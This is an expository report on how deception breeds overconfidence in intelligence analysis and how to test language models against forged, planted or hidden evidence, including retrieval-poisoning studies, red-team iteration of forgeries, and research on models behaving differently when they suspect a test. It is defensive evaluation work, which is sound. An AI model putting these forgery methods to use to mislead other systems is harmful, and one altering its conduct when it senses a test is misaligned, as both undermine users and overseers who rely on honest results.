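### Why a theory that explains everything raises confidence

Suppose analysts put the chance that a country has hidden weapons at 70%, and that this is the right figure. An inspection has a 40% chance of turning up suspicious equipment, which would raise the right figure to 90%. Finding nothing must then lower it to about 57%, because the two results have to average out to the 70% they started with:

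0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 57% ≈ 70%

An analyst who thinks the country is very good at hiding things might say 90% after a find and 75% after an empty search. His confidence will then average 81%, but the claim is true only 70% of the time, so his calibration gap is 11 points. He has become overconfident without being deceived, because he let both possible results count in favor of his theory. Another inspection would make him more overconfident.

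A search that finds nothing can be worthless as evidence, for example when the adversary knew about a satellite pass in advance. An analyst who dismisses an empty search for this reason should admit that he has learned nothing from it, and he shouldn't become more confident. Analysts who assumed that Iraq could hide almost anything had a reason to remain suspicious when searches found nothing, but no reason to become more certain.

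The same rule applies to the opposite error. An analyst who treats every report of weapons as planted evidence will become too confident that there are none.

### Why deception seems commoner than it is

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Heuer points out that famous deceptions are memorable, while historians rarely write about operations in which nobody tried to deceive anyone. An analyst who has studied Fortitude may therefore expect deception too often. Suppose 5% of documents are forged, and a certain oddity is four times as likely in a forged document as in a genuine one. An analyst who sees the oddity should put the chance of forgery at 17%, but one who assumes at the start that 30% of documents are forged will put it at 63%.

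Deception is also an attractive explanation. It makes confusing events look planned, when the real cause may be a blunder or an order that someone failed to follow. It fits the belief that enemies are devious, and spotting it can make an intelligence officer look sophisticated. Heuer cites an Israeli estimate from November 1977 that Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat went, and Egypt and Israel later made peace.

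Too many false alarms made the CIA less willing to look for real deception. James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, suspected a Soviet "master plot". Yuri Nosenko, a defector who seemed genuine, was under suspicion for years, and his case divided the agency. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) recounts that the episode left the CIA's operations officers hostile to the whole subject of deception. When the Reagan administration pressed them in the 1980s to pay more attention to Soviet deception, many saw it as the return of an imaginary threat.

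Some of that deception was real. The Soviet Union had disguised underground command centers near Moscow as research facilities. Bruce credits an Air Force group with exposing them in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of satellite pictures and looking for anomalies. The comparison could have shown this kind of suspicion to be wrong, because ordinary research facilities would presumably have changed in ordinary ways.

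It helps to decide in advance what would count for or against a suspicion, but people can change those criteria later. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, quotes a supervisor of the analysts who failed to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). The supervisor said they had agreed not to panic until they saw "X", but when X happened they decided to wait for Y, then for Z, and "by the time we saw 'Z,' the war was under way."

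### Warning a language model

A language model learns mostly from text whose authors were not trying to fool it, so some tendency to believe what it reads is reasonable. This becomes a fault, usually called truth bias, when the model believes a statement more than its source deserves. Testers could look for a simple form of it with Friedman's method, by asking one copy of a model for the probability of a claim and another for the probability of the reverse. If the two figures regularly total more than 100%, as the officials' did, the model is favoring whatever claim it is given.

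Warning a model that its sources may be deceptive had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. Shah and Ozgur included such a warning in their instructions, but one planted article still cut GPT-5's accuracy sharply. In Bi and colleagues' tests, a warning made two models less likely to recommend a fake brand, but that result alone doesn't show whether the models were better at recognizing fakes or were just making fewer recommendations. The difference matters because a model can trade one error for another, as Qwen did when Min and colleagues told it to answer "unknown" if in doubt.

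A vague warning such as "some sources may be unreliable" also doesn't determine how far the model's confidence should fall. The right level of confidence is defined if the prompt gives the share of sources the adversary controls, and information about each report's provenance (where it came from) should help even more.

Suppose a model reads many reports, each supporting a claim with a prior probability of 50%, and honest sources are right 80% of the time. Half the reports come from sources that nobody could have tampered with. The other half come from sources that each have a 60% chance of being controlled by a deceiver who always reports the opposite of the truth. Overall, 30% of the sources are controlled.

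| What the model does | Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the possibility of deception | 80% for every report | 24 points | 0.30 |
| Applies an accurate general warning | 56% for every report | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uses the provenance of each report | 80% or 32% | 0 | 0.19 |

The general warning removes the overconfidence, but leaves the model hardly more useful than one that always says 50%. If the model knows where each report came from, it can trust the good sources and treat reports from the others as weak evidence against what they claim. A tester could check whether a model does this by giving it identical reports with different source labels. None of the results above shows whether current models adjust by the right amount. Wan and colleagues found that models largely ignored signs of credibility, which is a reason to doubt it, though those models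 are old and the signs are easy to fake.

Provenance labels can be wrong as well. An agency's database might have described Curveball as a credible source in 2001, and a model that trusted the label would have been as confident as the analysts. In a simpler failure, the report from the exile group's source stayed in circulation without the warning attached, so a model searching the files could have found the report and missed the warning. Storing each warning with the report it concerns would prevent that without improving the model.

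Developers could also have the model fill in an ACH matrix and let software do the arithmetic and include the starting probabilities. This would avoid some of the mistakes that Dhami's analysts made. Of the five analysts whose scoring was consistent, four chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the other 29. The numbers are small, but they suggest that consistent scoring helps. The model would still have to judge how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, and it can easily write a plausible reason why a deceiver would have arranged any of it.

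One way to limit this is to ask the model for those judgments before it sees the evidence. For an inspection, it would estimate the chance of finding nothing if the weapons exist and the chance if they don't, and software would apply Bayes' rule to the result. The model could not then count both possible results in favor of its theory, or quietly replace X with Y as the analysts of 1973 did. Its estimates might still be poor.

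Heuer suggested that agencies set up a counterdeception staff to examine the largest questions, but warned against turning it into a permanent devil's advocate. A second model told to argue that the evidence is planted would have the same weakness, since it could make that argument about any file. Developers would need to test it on files they know contain no planted evidence. If it argues for deception just as persuasively there, its arguments should not change anyone's confidence.

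## How to measure overconfidence under deception

Testers can measure how much a deceiver adds to a model's overconfidence by giving the model the same case several times and changing only what the deceiver has done to the evidence. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) did this with questions about building rules. A model answered from a clean set of documents and from a set with false rules planted in it, and rated its confidence in each answer. Answers with the top rating were right 91% of the time with the clean documents but only 62% of the time with the planted rules. The model still gave the top rating to three quarters of its answers when the false rules were present.

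A test for intelligence work could follow the same pattern and add versions in which evidence is hidden or absent.

### Writing one case in four versions

Testers first invent a case, so they know the correct answer to the question they ask. Suppose the question is whether a freighter is carrying weapons components. It isn't, but an adversary wants the navy to board it. Every version of the case includes the same background note, which states that half the ships in the test carry such components and lists the documents an adversary could access.

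| Version | What the file contains | What a careful reader should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A genuine manifest listing machine parts, a port weight record that matches it, and an intercepted message about an urgent delivery | Almost certainly no weapons components |
| Planted | The same file, except that a forged manifest listing weapons components replaces the genuine one | Uncertain, because the weight record contradicts the manifest |
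| Hidden | Only the intercepted message, because the adversary has kept the other two documents from the analyst | Close to even odds |
| None | Only the background note and the question | Even odds |

The forged manifest replaces the genuine one because adding a document would lengthen the file, and extra text can by itself raise a model's confidence. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a comment on every page, clean or not, and changing only its wording. Testers could also write a harder planted version in which nothing contradicts the forgery. They should score it separately, because even a perfect reader could only allow for the chance that the manifest is forged.

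Half the cases should have "yes" as the right answer, with forgeries that point to "no". Otherwise the result may depend on which way the forgeries point. On problems that asked whether one number was larger than another, a wrong comment fooled Jev 1.13, one of Li and colleagues' models, 90% of the time when the comment was "false" but only 20% of the time when it was "true". The building-rules study made rules looser in some false documents and stricter in others. It did both for 127 of 130 rules, because the model writing the false documents refused to finish the other three pairs.

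A model can't answer questions about invented ships from memory, but the wording of a question can still give the answer away. Shah and Ozgur asked GPT-5 each of their questions four times without documents and dropped any it got right at least twice. That wouldn't work for yes-no questions, because a model guessing at random would get at least two right 69% of the time. For these, the version of each case with no evidence can serve as the check. If the model gets clearly more than half of those cases right, something in the wording is helping it.

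People should try the cases too. Shah and Ozgur's human volunteers did not know whether they were seeing the version with the false article, so they could not learn to ignore the top search result. Their high scores showed that the questions were fair.

### Asking for a probability and a decision

Testers then ask the model for the probability that the ship is carrying weapons components. They ask whether to board it in a separate session, so that neither answer influences the other. The boarding question has to state the stakes, such as the nine-to-one ratio of harm to benefit that set the 90% threshold in the earlier example.

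A test needs to record both a model's stated probability and its decision, because experiments disagree about which one goes wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. For each job, a model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. All the models overestimated their chances, but their decisions were roughly sensible given those estimates. Aggarwal found nearly the opposite in the market experiment described earlier, where models gave probabilities close to 50% and committed to an answer anyway.

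A model can also improve its decisions without improving its estimates much. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the jobs, which was the right share, but its stated chance of success fell much less. The models Barkan and colleagues tested are now old, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

The wording of a question can hide overconfidence. In Aggarwal's pilot runs, models stopped committing to answers when the prompt mentioned that 50 meant a coin flip or offered "unknowable" as an option, because either hint showed them the safe answer. An analyst in a hurry probably won't add such hints, so testers shouldn't either.

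Software that misreads the replies can distort the measurement as much. Aggarwal used a strict program that accepted only answers labeled "decision" and a looser one that also accepted labels such as "response". For some combinations of model and condition, the two programs' results differed by up to 100 percentage points.

### Scoring each version separately

For each version v of N cases, let cᵢ(v) be the model's confidence in the answer it chose for case i, and let rᵢ(v) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

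Calibration gap in version v = (1/N) Σ [cᵢ(v) − rᵢ(v)]

Confidence shift in version v = (1/N) Σ [cᵢ(v) − cᵢ(honest)]

False-alarm rate = honest cases the model treats as deception / all honest cases

Confidence here means confidence in the chosen answer, so a 20% chance that a ship carries weapons components counts as 80% confidence that it doesn't. (An answer of exactly 50% counts as half right.) Without this conversion, errors can cancel out. Suppose forgeries fool a model about 100 ships, half of which carry weapons components. The model gives the ships that carry them a 20% chance and the ships that don't an 80% chance. Its probabilities average 50%, which matches the share of ships that carry them, so the gap appears to be zero even though every answer is wrong. With the conversion, the model has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy, a gap of 80 points.

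The confidence shift shows whether the model detected anything wrong with the evidence. When Li and colleagues planted a false result, Jev 1.13's average confidence fell from 93% to 83%, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 37%. Its confidence moved in the right direction, but it fell by only 10 points while accuracy fell by 58.

A forgery can reverse a model's answer and still produce a shift of zero, as when the model goes from 90% "no" to 90% "yes". Testers should therefore also record the probability the model gives to the true answer. Li and colleagues did this for the problems each model had solved on the clean page. Planted comments lowered that probability in 87% to 99% of these problems, depending on the model and the kind of comment, and the model still answered many of the affected problems correctly.

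The choice of bins can change expected calibration error a great deal. For the same 257 answers, Aggarwal got 0.08 with 5 bins but 0.21 with 10. Testers should choose the bins in advance and report the Brier score too.

A commander who acts only on answers above a confidence cutoff needs to know what share of those answers are wrong. Raising the cutoff may not help, because Li and colleagues found that a higher cutoff sometimes increased that share.

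To measure false alarms, testers can ask the model for the probability that someone tampered with the file, and count any answer above 50% on an untampered file as a false alarm. They should ask this last or in a separate session, since the question suggests deception. Some untampered files should contain oddities, such as a misspelled port or a late entry. If only forgeries look odd, the measured false-alarm rate will be too low.

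Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when deception is rare. Suppose an adversary has planted evidence in 2% of files, and a model flags 90% of those and 5% of honest files. Only about 27% of the flagged files will contain planted evidence, and analysts may start to ignore the flags.

### What one overall score hides

Here is an invented result for a model that reads 10,000 files, 200 of which contain planted evidence.

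| Version | Share of files | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
| Planted | 2% | 84% | 37% | 47 points |
| All files | 100% | 86% | 84% | about 2 points |

The overall gap is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 47, or about 1.9 points. Most buyers would be happy with a model that is 2 points overconfident, and they couldn't tell from that figure that its answers about planted files are usually wrong. The overall score also gives developers a poor incentive, because removing the 1-point gap on honest files would improve it by 0.98 points, while removing the whole 47-point gap on planted files would improve it by 0.94.

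The overall figure also depends on the mix of files, which the testers choose. If half the files were planted, the same model would have an overall gap of 24 points. With separate scores, a user can calculate the gap for whatever share of planted files seems realistic. In this example, the gap passes 5 points when the share reaches about 9%.

However, a large gap on planted files doesn't prove that the model reasons badly. Suppose nobody could tell the planted files from the honest ones. A perfectly calibrated reader who gave the same answers as this model would then have to state 84% confidence in every answer, because 84% of the answers are right overall. That reader would also have a 47-point gap on the planted files. So the gap shows how exposed the commander is when a forgery arrives, but testers need another measure to tell whether the model could have done better.

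Testers can check whether a model adjusts its confidence for deception by telling it what share of the files an adversary has planted, and then changing that share. Suppose the model's answers are right for 85% of the genuine files and 37% of the planted ones. If the stated share rises from 2% to 30% and the answers stay the same, the model's average confidence should fall to 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 71%. A model that still reports 86% has not adjusted for the warning. The testers would also have to mix or weight the files to match each share they state, or the warning would be false.

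A model can also do better when a file contains a clue, like the weight record that contradicts the forged manifest. If people who see the same file notice the conflict but the model doesn't become less confident, the fault is probably in the model.

### What a model with no judgment would score

A simple strategy can score well on some of these measures. In the following invented test, honest files point to the right answer 90% of the time and planted files always point to the wrong one.

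| Strategy | Gap on honest files | Gap on planted files | Planted files flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every file, with 90% confidence | 0 | +90 points | 0% | 0% |
| Suspect every file and always say 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Suspect every file and believe the opposite, with 90% confidence | +80 points | −10 points | 100% | 100% |

The model that always outputs 50% is useless, even though it has no calibration gap in either version and flags every forgery. Testers can detect it by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of planted files flagged. All three strategies then score zero, as would a model that flagged files at random. Aggarwal used the same kind of subtraction to compare how often models declined unpredictable versus answerable questions.

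Aggarwal's results show why testers should work out these baselines early. Before seeing the data, Aggarwal set a target of 42 for one measure. A model that declined every question would have scored 50, because declining was correct for three quarters of the questions.

A strategy can also pass by relying on an accident of wording. In three of Aggarwal's question sets, every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a program that looked only for that word would have had a perfect score. Forgeries may have similar giveaways. If a language model wrote all the forged manifests and people wrote the genuine ones, the model under test might learn to recognize a writing style. One way to check is to test whether a simple program can tell forged files from genuine ones by their length, vocabulary or formatting.

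Control questions with definite answers help to distinguish caution from confusion. An evaluator could show the model the planted file and ask what cargo the manifest lists, or whether the weight record agrees with it. The model can answer both from the file even if the manifest is forged. If it gets them wrong, it can't read the file, and its low confidence about the actual cargo isn't evidence of good judgment. If it refuses to answer, it is too suspicious to be useful.

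### How many cases a test needs

To measure an accuracy near p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, testers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

independent cases. For an accuracy near 50% and a margin of 5 points, that comes to 384.2, so they need 385. This is the most they would need for that margin, because the formula gives its largest answer at 50%. A hundred cases would give a margin of about 10 points.

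Each version needs its own 385 cases. If testers drew files at random from a stream in which 2% were planted, they would need about 19,250 files to get 385 planted ones. They need far fewer if they write the planted versions themselves and adjust for their rarity afterward. If they ask for a probability and a decision in separate sessions, 385 cases in four versions take 3,080 sessions, which is a small number for a computer to run.

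Measuring rare events may take more cases. If a model raises no false alarms in 385 honest cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 0.8%.

The 385 cases also have to be independent, so several versions of one case count only once. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) rewrote the same news articles in four styles and counted only the original articles as its sample. Repeated runs of the same question aren't independent cases either. Shah and Ozgur asked each question ten times, which gave 5,870 answers per version. If all of those were independent, GPT-5's accuracy without the false article would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points. When they grouped the answers by fictional world and run, the margin was 3 points, and even that may be too narrow because the ten runs used the same questions. A tester who makes 385 ships from one template,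 changing only the names, may learn little more than they would from a single ship.

When a test includes several versions of each case, a common way to estimate the score's uncertainty is to resample whole cases. A program draws cases at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all versions of each drawn case together, and recalculates the score. The spread of the results after a few thousand rounds measures the uncertainty. The building-rules study did this with 125 groups of questions and found that planted rules increased expected calibration error by 0.21, with a 95% range of 0.13 to 0.28.

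### Fixed forgeries and a red team that adapts

Testers can write all their forgeries before the model sees any of them. Every model then faces the same set, so testers can compare models and check whether a new version has improved. But the score is an average over the forgeries the testers thought of, and an adversary can use one that is more deceptive than average.

Li and colleagues found that false results led Jev 1.13 to the intended wrong answer on 63% of problems, and misstatements of what the numbers meant did so on 61%. At least one of the two worked on 86% of problems. An adversary who could try both on a copy of the model, and then plant the one that worked, would succeed much more often than either average suggests, and might have more than two deceptions to choose from.

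A red team, a group that plays the adversary, can search for the worst case directly. Its members plant a document, see how the model responds, and revise the document until the model is confidently wrong or they run out of time. Their best forgery gives a lower bound on the worst case, since a real adversary could find the same one or a better one. A failed search is weaker evidence. If sixty independent drafts all fail, drafts of that kind probably work less than 5% of the time, but an adversary with a better idea might still succeed. A red team should therefore report how many attempts it made, how long it had and what it knew about the model.

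The team also has to retest forgeries that succeed. If it tries 100 worthless forgeries on a model that is wrong 5% of the time anyway, about five will seem to work by chance. The team should therefore rerun the chosen forgery in new sessions and calculate the lower bound only from those runs.

A model that is well calibrated on files without hidden or fabricated evidence still needs red-team testing. Obadinma and Zhu found that one method for improving calibration made a model less overconfident but more vulnerable to their attacks.

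Testers can add successful forgeries to the fixed set for the next model, but once developers have trained a model to resist them, a good score no longer shows how it would handle new ones. Reducing one weakness can also make another worse. When Li and colleagues told Jev 1.13 to weigh outside comments cautiously against the records on the page, false results succeeded on 44% of problems, down from 62%, but misstatements of what the numbers meant succeeded on 67%, up from 61%. A test with only one kind of forgery would have shown only one of these effects.

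Some developers already combine fixed tests with adversarial ones to study other kinds of behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

### Can any test represent deception?

Deception may be too varied to sample, and a deceiver can study the test and do something else. These are good reasons not to treat the average from a fixed set of tests as a forecast of what will happen in a war, and to give a model that passes only limited credit.

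A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If a simple forged manifest produces a 47-point gap, the model has that weakness whatever else adversaries may invent. Testers can also measure how well a defense carries over to unfamiliar tricks by leaving one kind of trick out of its development. For example, they could develop a defense using forged manifests and copied news stories, then test it on selective hiding. If it fails there, it probably won't work against a trick nobody has thought of yet.

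More realistic test material would also help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replay real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, to see how a new one would respond. An intelligence agency could do the same with its analysts' past questions and add forged documents to the evidence for some of them. It would have to choose questions whose answers have since become known, which may leave out the hardest ones.

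### A model that suspects a test

A model may be warier in a test than in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models may behave differently when they detect a test, which can make the results look better or worse than they should.

A model's beliefs about what a test measures may affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to obstacles and warnings during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true aim and telling it a false one both changed its success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, so testers can't assume that tests always overstate performance. The study didn't involve forged evidence,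 but a model that guesses it is being tested for gullibility could well become more suspicious.

Testers can check for this by running the planted cases three ways: with no mention of a test, with a note that it is a test, and with a note that the test is about forged documents. If only the last note makes the gap much smaller, the model can spot forgeries but doesn't normally look for them. In that case, a good score without the note may mean the model guessed the aim. Putting a few planted files among many honest ones makes the aim harder to guess. A model that suspects forgeries should also be less confident about the honest files, so an agency can look for suspicion by comparing the model's confidence on those files with its confidence on similar files in everyday work.

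These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test awareness the blind spot of every test based on behavior, although it cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual.

### Military testing in 2026

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in August 2026 the Pentagon had no independent way to measure Maven's accuracy and relied largely on tests supplied by the companies that sell the models. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. It had also cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025.

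Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centers. They propose comparing models with human analysts on classified data, testing how closely operators check a model's output when working at wartime speed, and repeating adversarial tests for each new version. The adversarial tests would cover invented facts and prompt injection, which usually means hiding instructions in something the model reads.

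Their proposals don't mention calibration or forged evidence. A forged manifest can mislead a model without containing hidden instructions, so a model could pass a test for hidden instructions and still believe the manifest. But the centers they describe could run matched versions of the same cases with little extra equipment, and the centers' human analysts could show which forgeries a careful reader would catch.

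Time may be the harder problem, because Pentagon policy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release. Software can run a fixed set of a few thousand sessions well within that period. A red team needs longer to learn a model's tendencies, and an adversary can keep trying after the 30 days end.

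## Turning historical deceptions into test cases

Testers who invent an adversary also have to invent its tricks, and a real adversary may think of better ones. Historical deceptions avoid this problem because professionals with a great deal at stake devised them. Archives also hold many of the reports that the targets read, and historians now know what was really happening. For example, a tester could give a model the reports that German intelligence had in May 1944 and ask where the Allies will land.

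The model would answer Normandy because its training data covers D-Day. Such prior knowledge is the main obstacle to using history as a test, and it can distort a score even when the cases are less famous. Suppose a model recognizes 60 of 100 historical cases, gets all of them right, and states 99% confidence. In the other 40, the deception usually works, and the model is right 35% of the time but states 85% confidence. Over the whole set, its confidence averages 93% and its accuracy is 74%, a calibration gap of 19 points. On the cases it doesn't recognize, the gap is 50 points. The 50-point gap is the better guide to a future war, because no model's training data can include the outcome.

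### Keeping the answer from the model

The simplest remedy is to change the names, places and dates. This works poorly if the story is distinctive. A model may recognize a war in which two countries attack a third on a religious holiday, across a canal and a plateau, whatever the tester calls them. Heavier disguise can change what the evidence means. If a tester moves a nuclear test to a country that has never held one, the reader can no longer use past tests as a reason to expect another. The tester can add a history of past tests in a background note, but each added fact makes the case easier to recognize.

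Another remedy is to use files that governments declassified after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have memorized those documents, but it usually knows how the events turned out, and the next generation of models will probably train on the documents too. The files also have gaps. Burr (2013), who edited a release of State Department papers on India's nuclear test site, notes that officials withheld more than 20 documents completely. The strongest version of this remedy would be for an intelligence agency to use operations it has never made public, although outsiders couldn't check the results.

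Testers can also invent a case with the same structure as a real one. They keep the order of the reports, what the target expected, and which sources the deceiver controlled, and write a new story around them. A government hiding a nuclear test from satellites might become a mining company hiding a shaft from inspectors' drones. The model can't have memorized the answer, but the testers now decide how strong each clue is, and the case will be unrealistic if they judge this badly.

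Whichever remedy they choose, testers should check that it worked by showing the model the same file in a separate session and asking it to name the real operation. They should repeat this at each stage of the case, since a model may recognize the story only when the last report arrives. If the model names the right operation, they should score that case separately. A model that can't name it may still loosely associate similar stories with an attack. Testers should also run the case with the real names. If the model does much better with them, its memory is helping, and the disguised version gives the more accurate score.

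Testers also know how each case ended, and they may pick out the reports that pointed to that outcome. An American review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, written that December, warned that what seemed clear afterward "did not, could not, seem so clear then" (quoted in Penney, 2012, *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). The best protection is to set a cutoff date and include everything the analysts had received by then, even the dull reports. If there is too much, testers can draw a random sample.

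### India's nuclear tests, May 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, where India had tested a device in 1974. The US ambassador showed a senior Indian official one of the pictures and warned him that a test would backfire, and India did not go ahead. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) argues that the picture taught India which signs American analysts looked for.

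In 1998 the people preparing a new test avoided those signs. They worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn. They put netting over the shafts and covered the cables with sand and local plants. Scientists traveled in small groups under false names and wore fatigues at the site to look like maintenance troops from above. Communications used code names for the shafts, such as "Taj Mahal". Even senior cabinet ministers did not know of the decision to test.

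American agencies observed Pokhran regularly but not constantly, according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress (Best, 1998). One person's calculation, posted by the Federation of American Scientists (1998), put the tests in the middle of a gap in satellite coverage, about two and a half hours before the next chance to observe the site. The calculation doesn't show that India chose the hour because of the gap.

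Indian leaders gave conflicting signals about their nuclear plans. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". After it took office in March, Indian leaders told American officials that they were unlikely to do anything hasty and were reviewing their whole security policy. On April 13 a CIA paper suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent (Richelson, 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*). India carried out three tests on May 11 and announced two more on May 13.

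David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the failure for the CIA's director. His full report was still classified when Richelson wrote, but he described his findings at a news conference (transcript in Federation of American Scientists, 1998). He blamed a "mindset" among both analysts and policymakers. They assumed that Indian politicians would drop a campaign promise once they saw its consequences, as Western politicians often do, and they saw no reason for India to endanger economic benefits by testing. The agencies also collected more pictures than their staff could study, and only one analyst worked regularly on the Indian site. When a reporter asked how far this was an American failure and how far an Indian success, Jeremiah said the two were "about equal."

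Jeremiah also had ten analysts spend five days rereading the evidence. Knowing the outcome, they could piece together signs that something was coming. But he pointed out that much of the same activity had gone on at Pokhran throughout the 1990s, so the original analysts had to notice what was unusual in the last few days. A test file containing only the suspicious pictures from May would make this look far easier than it was.

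Anyone writing the file also has to decide how to handle some disputed facts. Clark says that India drew satellite surveillance to a missile range on the other side of the country by faking preparations for a long-range missile test. Jeremiah gave little credence to a similar story when a reporter asked him about it. The safest choice is to leave the diversion out or put it in a separate version. Whether to include the satellite pictures is a bigger question. Burr says that they could have given early warning but that nobody analyzed them in time. Including them tests how well a model reads pictures, while omitting them tests what it concludes from a lack of evidence, which is closer to the position of the policymakers in Washington.

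The events of 1995 and 1996 seem to offer a ready comparison. Many signs of preparation were visible then, although analysts found the pictures "as clear as mud", and on January 24, 1996, State Department intelligence correctly judged a test unlikely. A reader who judged by visible activity alone would have wrongly expected a test then and missed the tests that did happen, which had few visible signs beforehand.

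But the earlier signs also came from real preparations, which India's prime minister had authorized, and Jeremiah thought American pressure had probably averted a test. The right answer to "Is India preparing a test?" was therefore yes in both cases. Testers could use the pair only to ask whether a test would follow, and that depended partly on what Washington did with the intelligence.

### Egypt and Syria, October 1973

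On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising Israeli and American intelligence. Both armies had moved troops toward the front beforehand, but they had held similar exercises in earlier years. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had threatened war many times. He had declared 1971 the "year of decisions", but no war came that year. A scare in May 1973 also ended without a war. Penney considers it reasonable that analysts took the movements in the fall for another exercise and Sadat's threats for a negotiating tactic.

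Israeli military intelligence had a further reason for confidence, a belief that Israelis later called "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Such a belief can make almost any warning look weak. Suppose it leads an analyst to put the chance of an attack at 2%. Troop movements that are five times as likely before an attack as before an exercise should then raise the estimate only to about 9%. The analyst has calculated correctly from that starting estimate, so more reports of troop movements won't help much unless the analyst also asks whether Egypt might fight without those weapons.

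A US National Intelligence Estimate in May 1973 judged that if Egypt did attack, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences". *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a CIA web page introducing the documents, says that the agency's analysts did not explore the possibility of a war fought for political aims at the risk of losing. That may be fair to the agency's own analysis, but the idea was in the estimate five months before the war. In the matrix described earlier, analysts had the correct column but gave it too little weight.

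The warnings were specific. In mid-September the CIA circulated a report that Syria's movements were preparations for war disguised as training, and that senior Egyptian and Syrian officers had planned a joint operation under the same cover. According to a September 29 report, Syria planned to attack with at least four divisions on an 80-kilometer front, and brigade commanders already had their orders. Only a small group of readers received these reports. There was also contrary evidence. On October 3 the CIA reported a judgment that the Syrian preparations were defensive.

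American analysts also assumed that Israel would know if an attack was coming. The day before the war, they reported that Israel regarded Egypt's maneuvers as normal and Syria's as defensive, according to Ynetnews' *Kissinger's message*. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA declassified intel files reveal briefings on Israel* (2016) reports that, on the same day, American analysts judged that Egypt's exercises did not appear to be preparations for an offensive. The analysts were relying on Israel's judgment, so their apparent agreement with it was not independent confirmation.

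### October 1973 as a test

The 1973 reports suit a test better than the Indian ones because many have dates and describe what a source said. The testers would disguise the countries, then ask the model for the probability of a major attack by a fixed date, the day after the last reports. Without a fixed date, a model could raise its probability only because it assumed a longer period.

Each test case also needs a matching case in which the same signs were innocent. Egypt's real exercises from earlier years would be ideal if the files were available. The scare of May 1973 is a weaker choice, because Egypt may really have been considering an attack. The invented case below matches the real one until the last batch of evidence.

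| Evidence arriving | Attack case | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Background note | Earlier exercises and threats came to nothing; half the build-ups in the test end in an attack | The same |
| Mid-September | A source reports a joint attack disguised as training | The same |
| September 29 | A source describes an assault plan and says commanders have their orders | The same, but the orders are for a rehearsal and the source doesn't know it |
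| October 3 | An officer says the build-up is defensive | The same |
| October 5 and 6 | The exercises go on, and a friendly power flies its citizens' families home | The exercises go on, and the families stay |

The twin is plausible because armies write many plans they don't use. CIA sources had access to some of Syria's plans for an assault in the spring of 1973, months before the war. The flights are real too. In an October 6 briefing for President Nixon, analysts judged that Soviet aircraft were probably evacuating Soviet dependents from Egypt and Syria.

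The testers should leave the official conclusions of the time out of the file, such as the October 4 memorandum that called major hostilities unlikely. They can add the memorandum in a second version of the file. If the model then gives a much lower probability of major hostilities, even though the memorandum contains no new facts, the model is deferring to the analysts. Some deference is reasonable, because the analysts may have known things that were not in the file.

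The model gives a probability after each of the four dated batches, each time in a new session that contains everything so far. Let pₜ be its probability of an attack at date t, let T be the number of dates, and let y be 1 if an attack comes and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a case is the average of the Brier scores at each date:

Case score = (1/T) Σ (pₜ − y)²

The pair's score is the average of the two case scores. The files are identical on the first three dates and half the build-ups end in an attack, so the best answer on those dates is 50%. A good reader can tell the two cases apart only on the last date. The readers in this example are invented.

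| Reader | First three dates, both cases | Last date, attack case and twin | Score on the attack case | Score on the twin | Score on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence | 50% | 80% and 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expects another exercise | 10% | 10% and 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recognizes October 1973 | 95% | 95% and 95% | under 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

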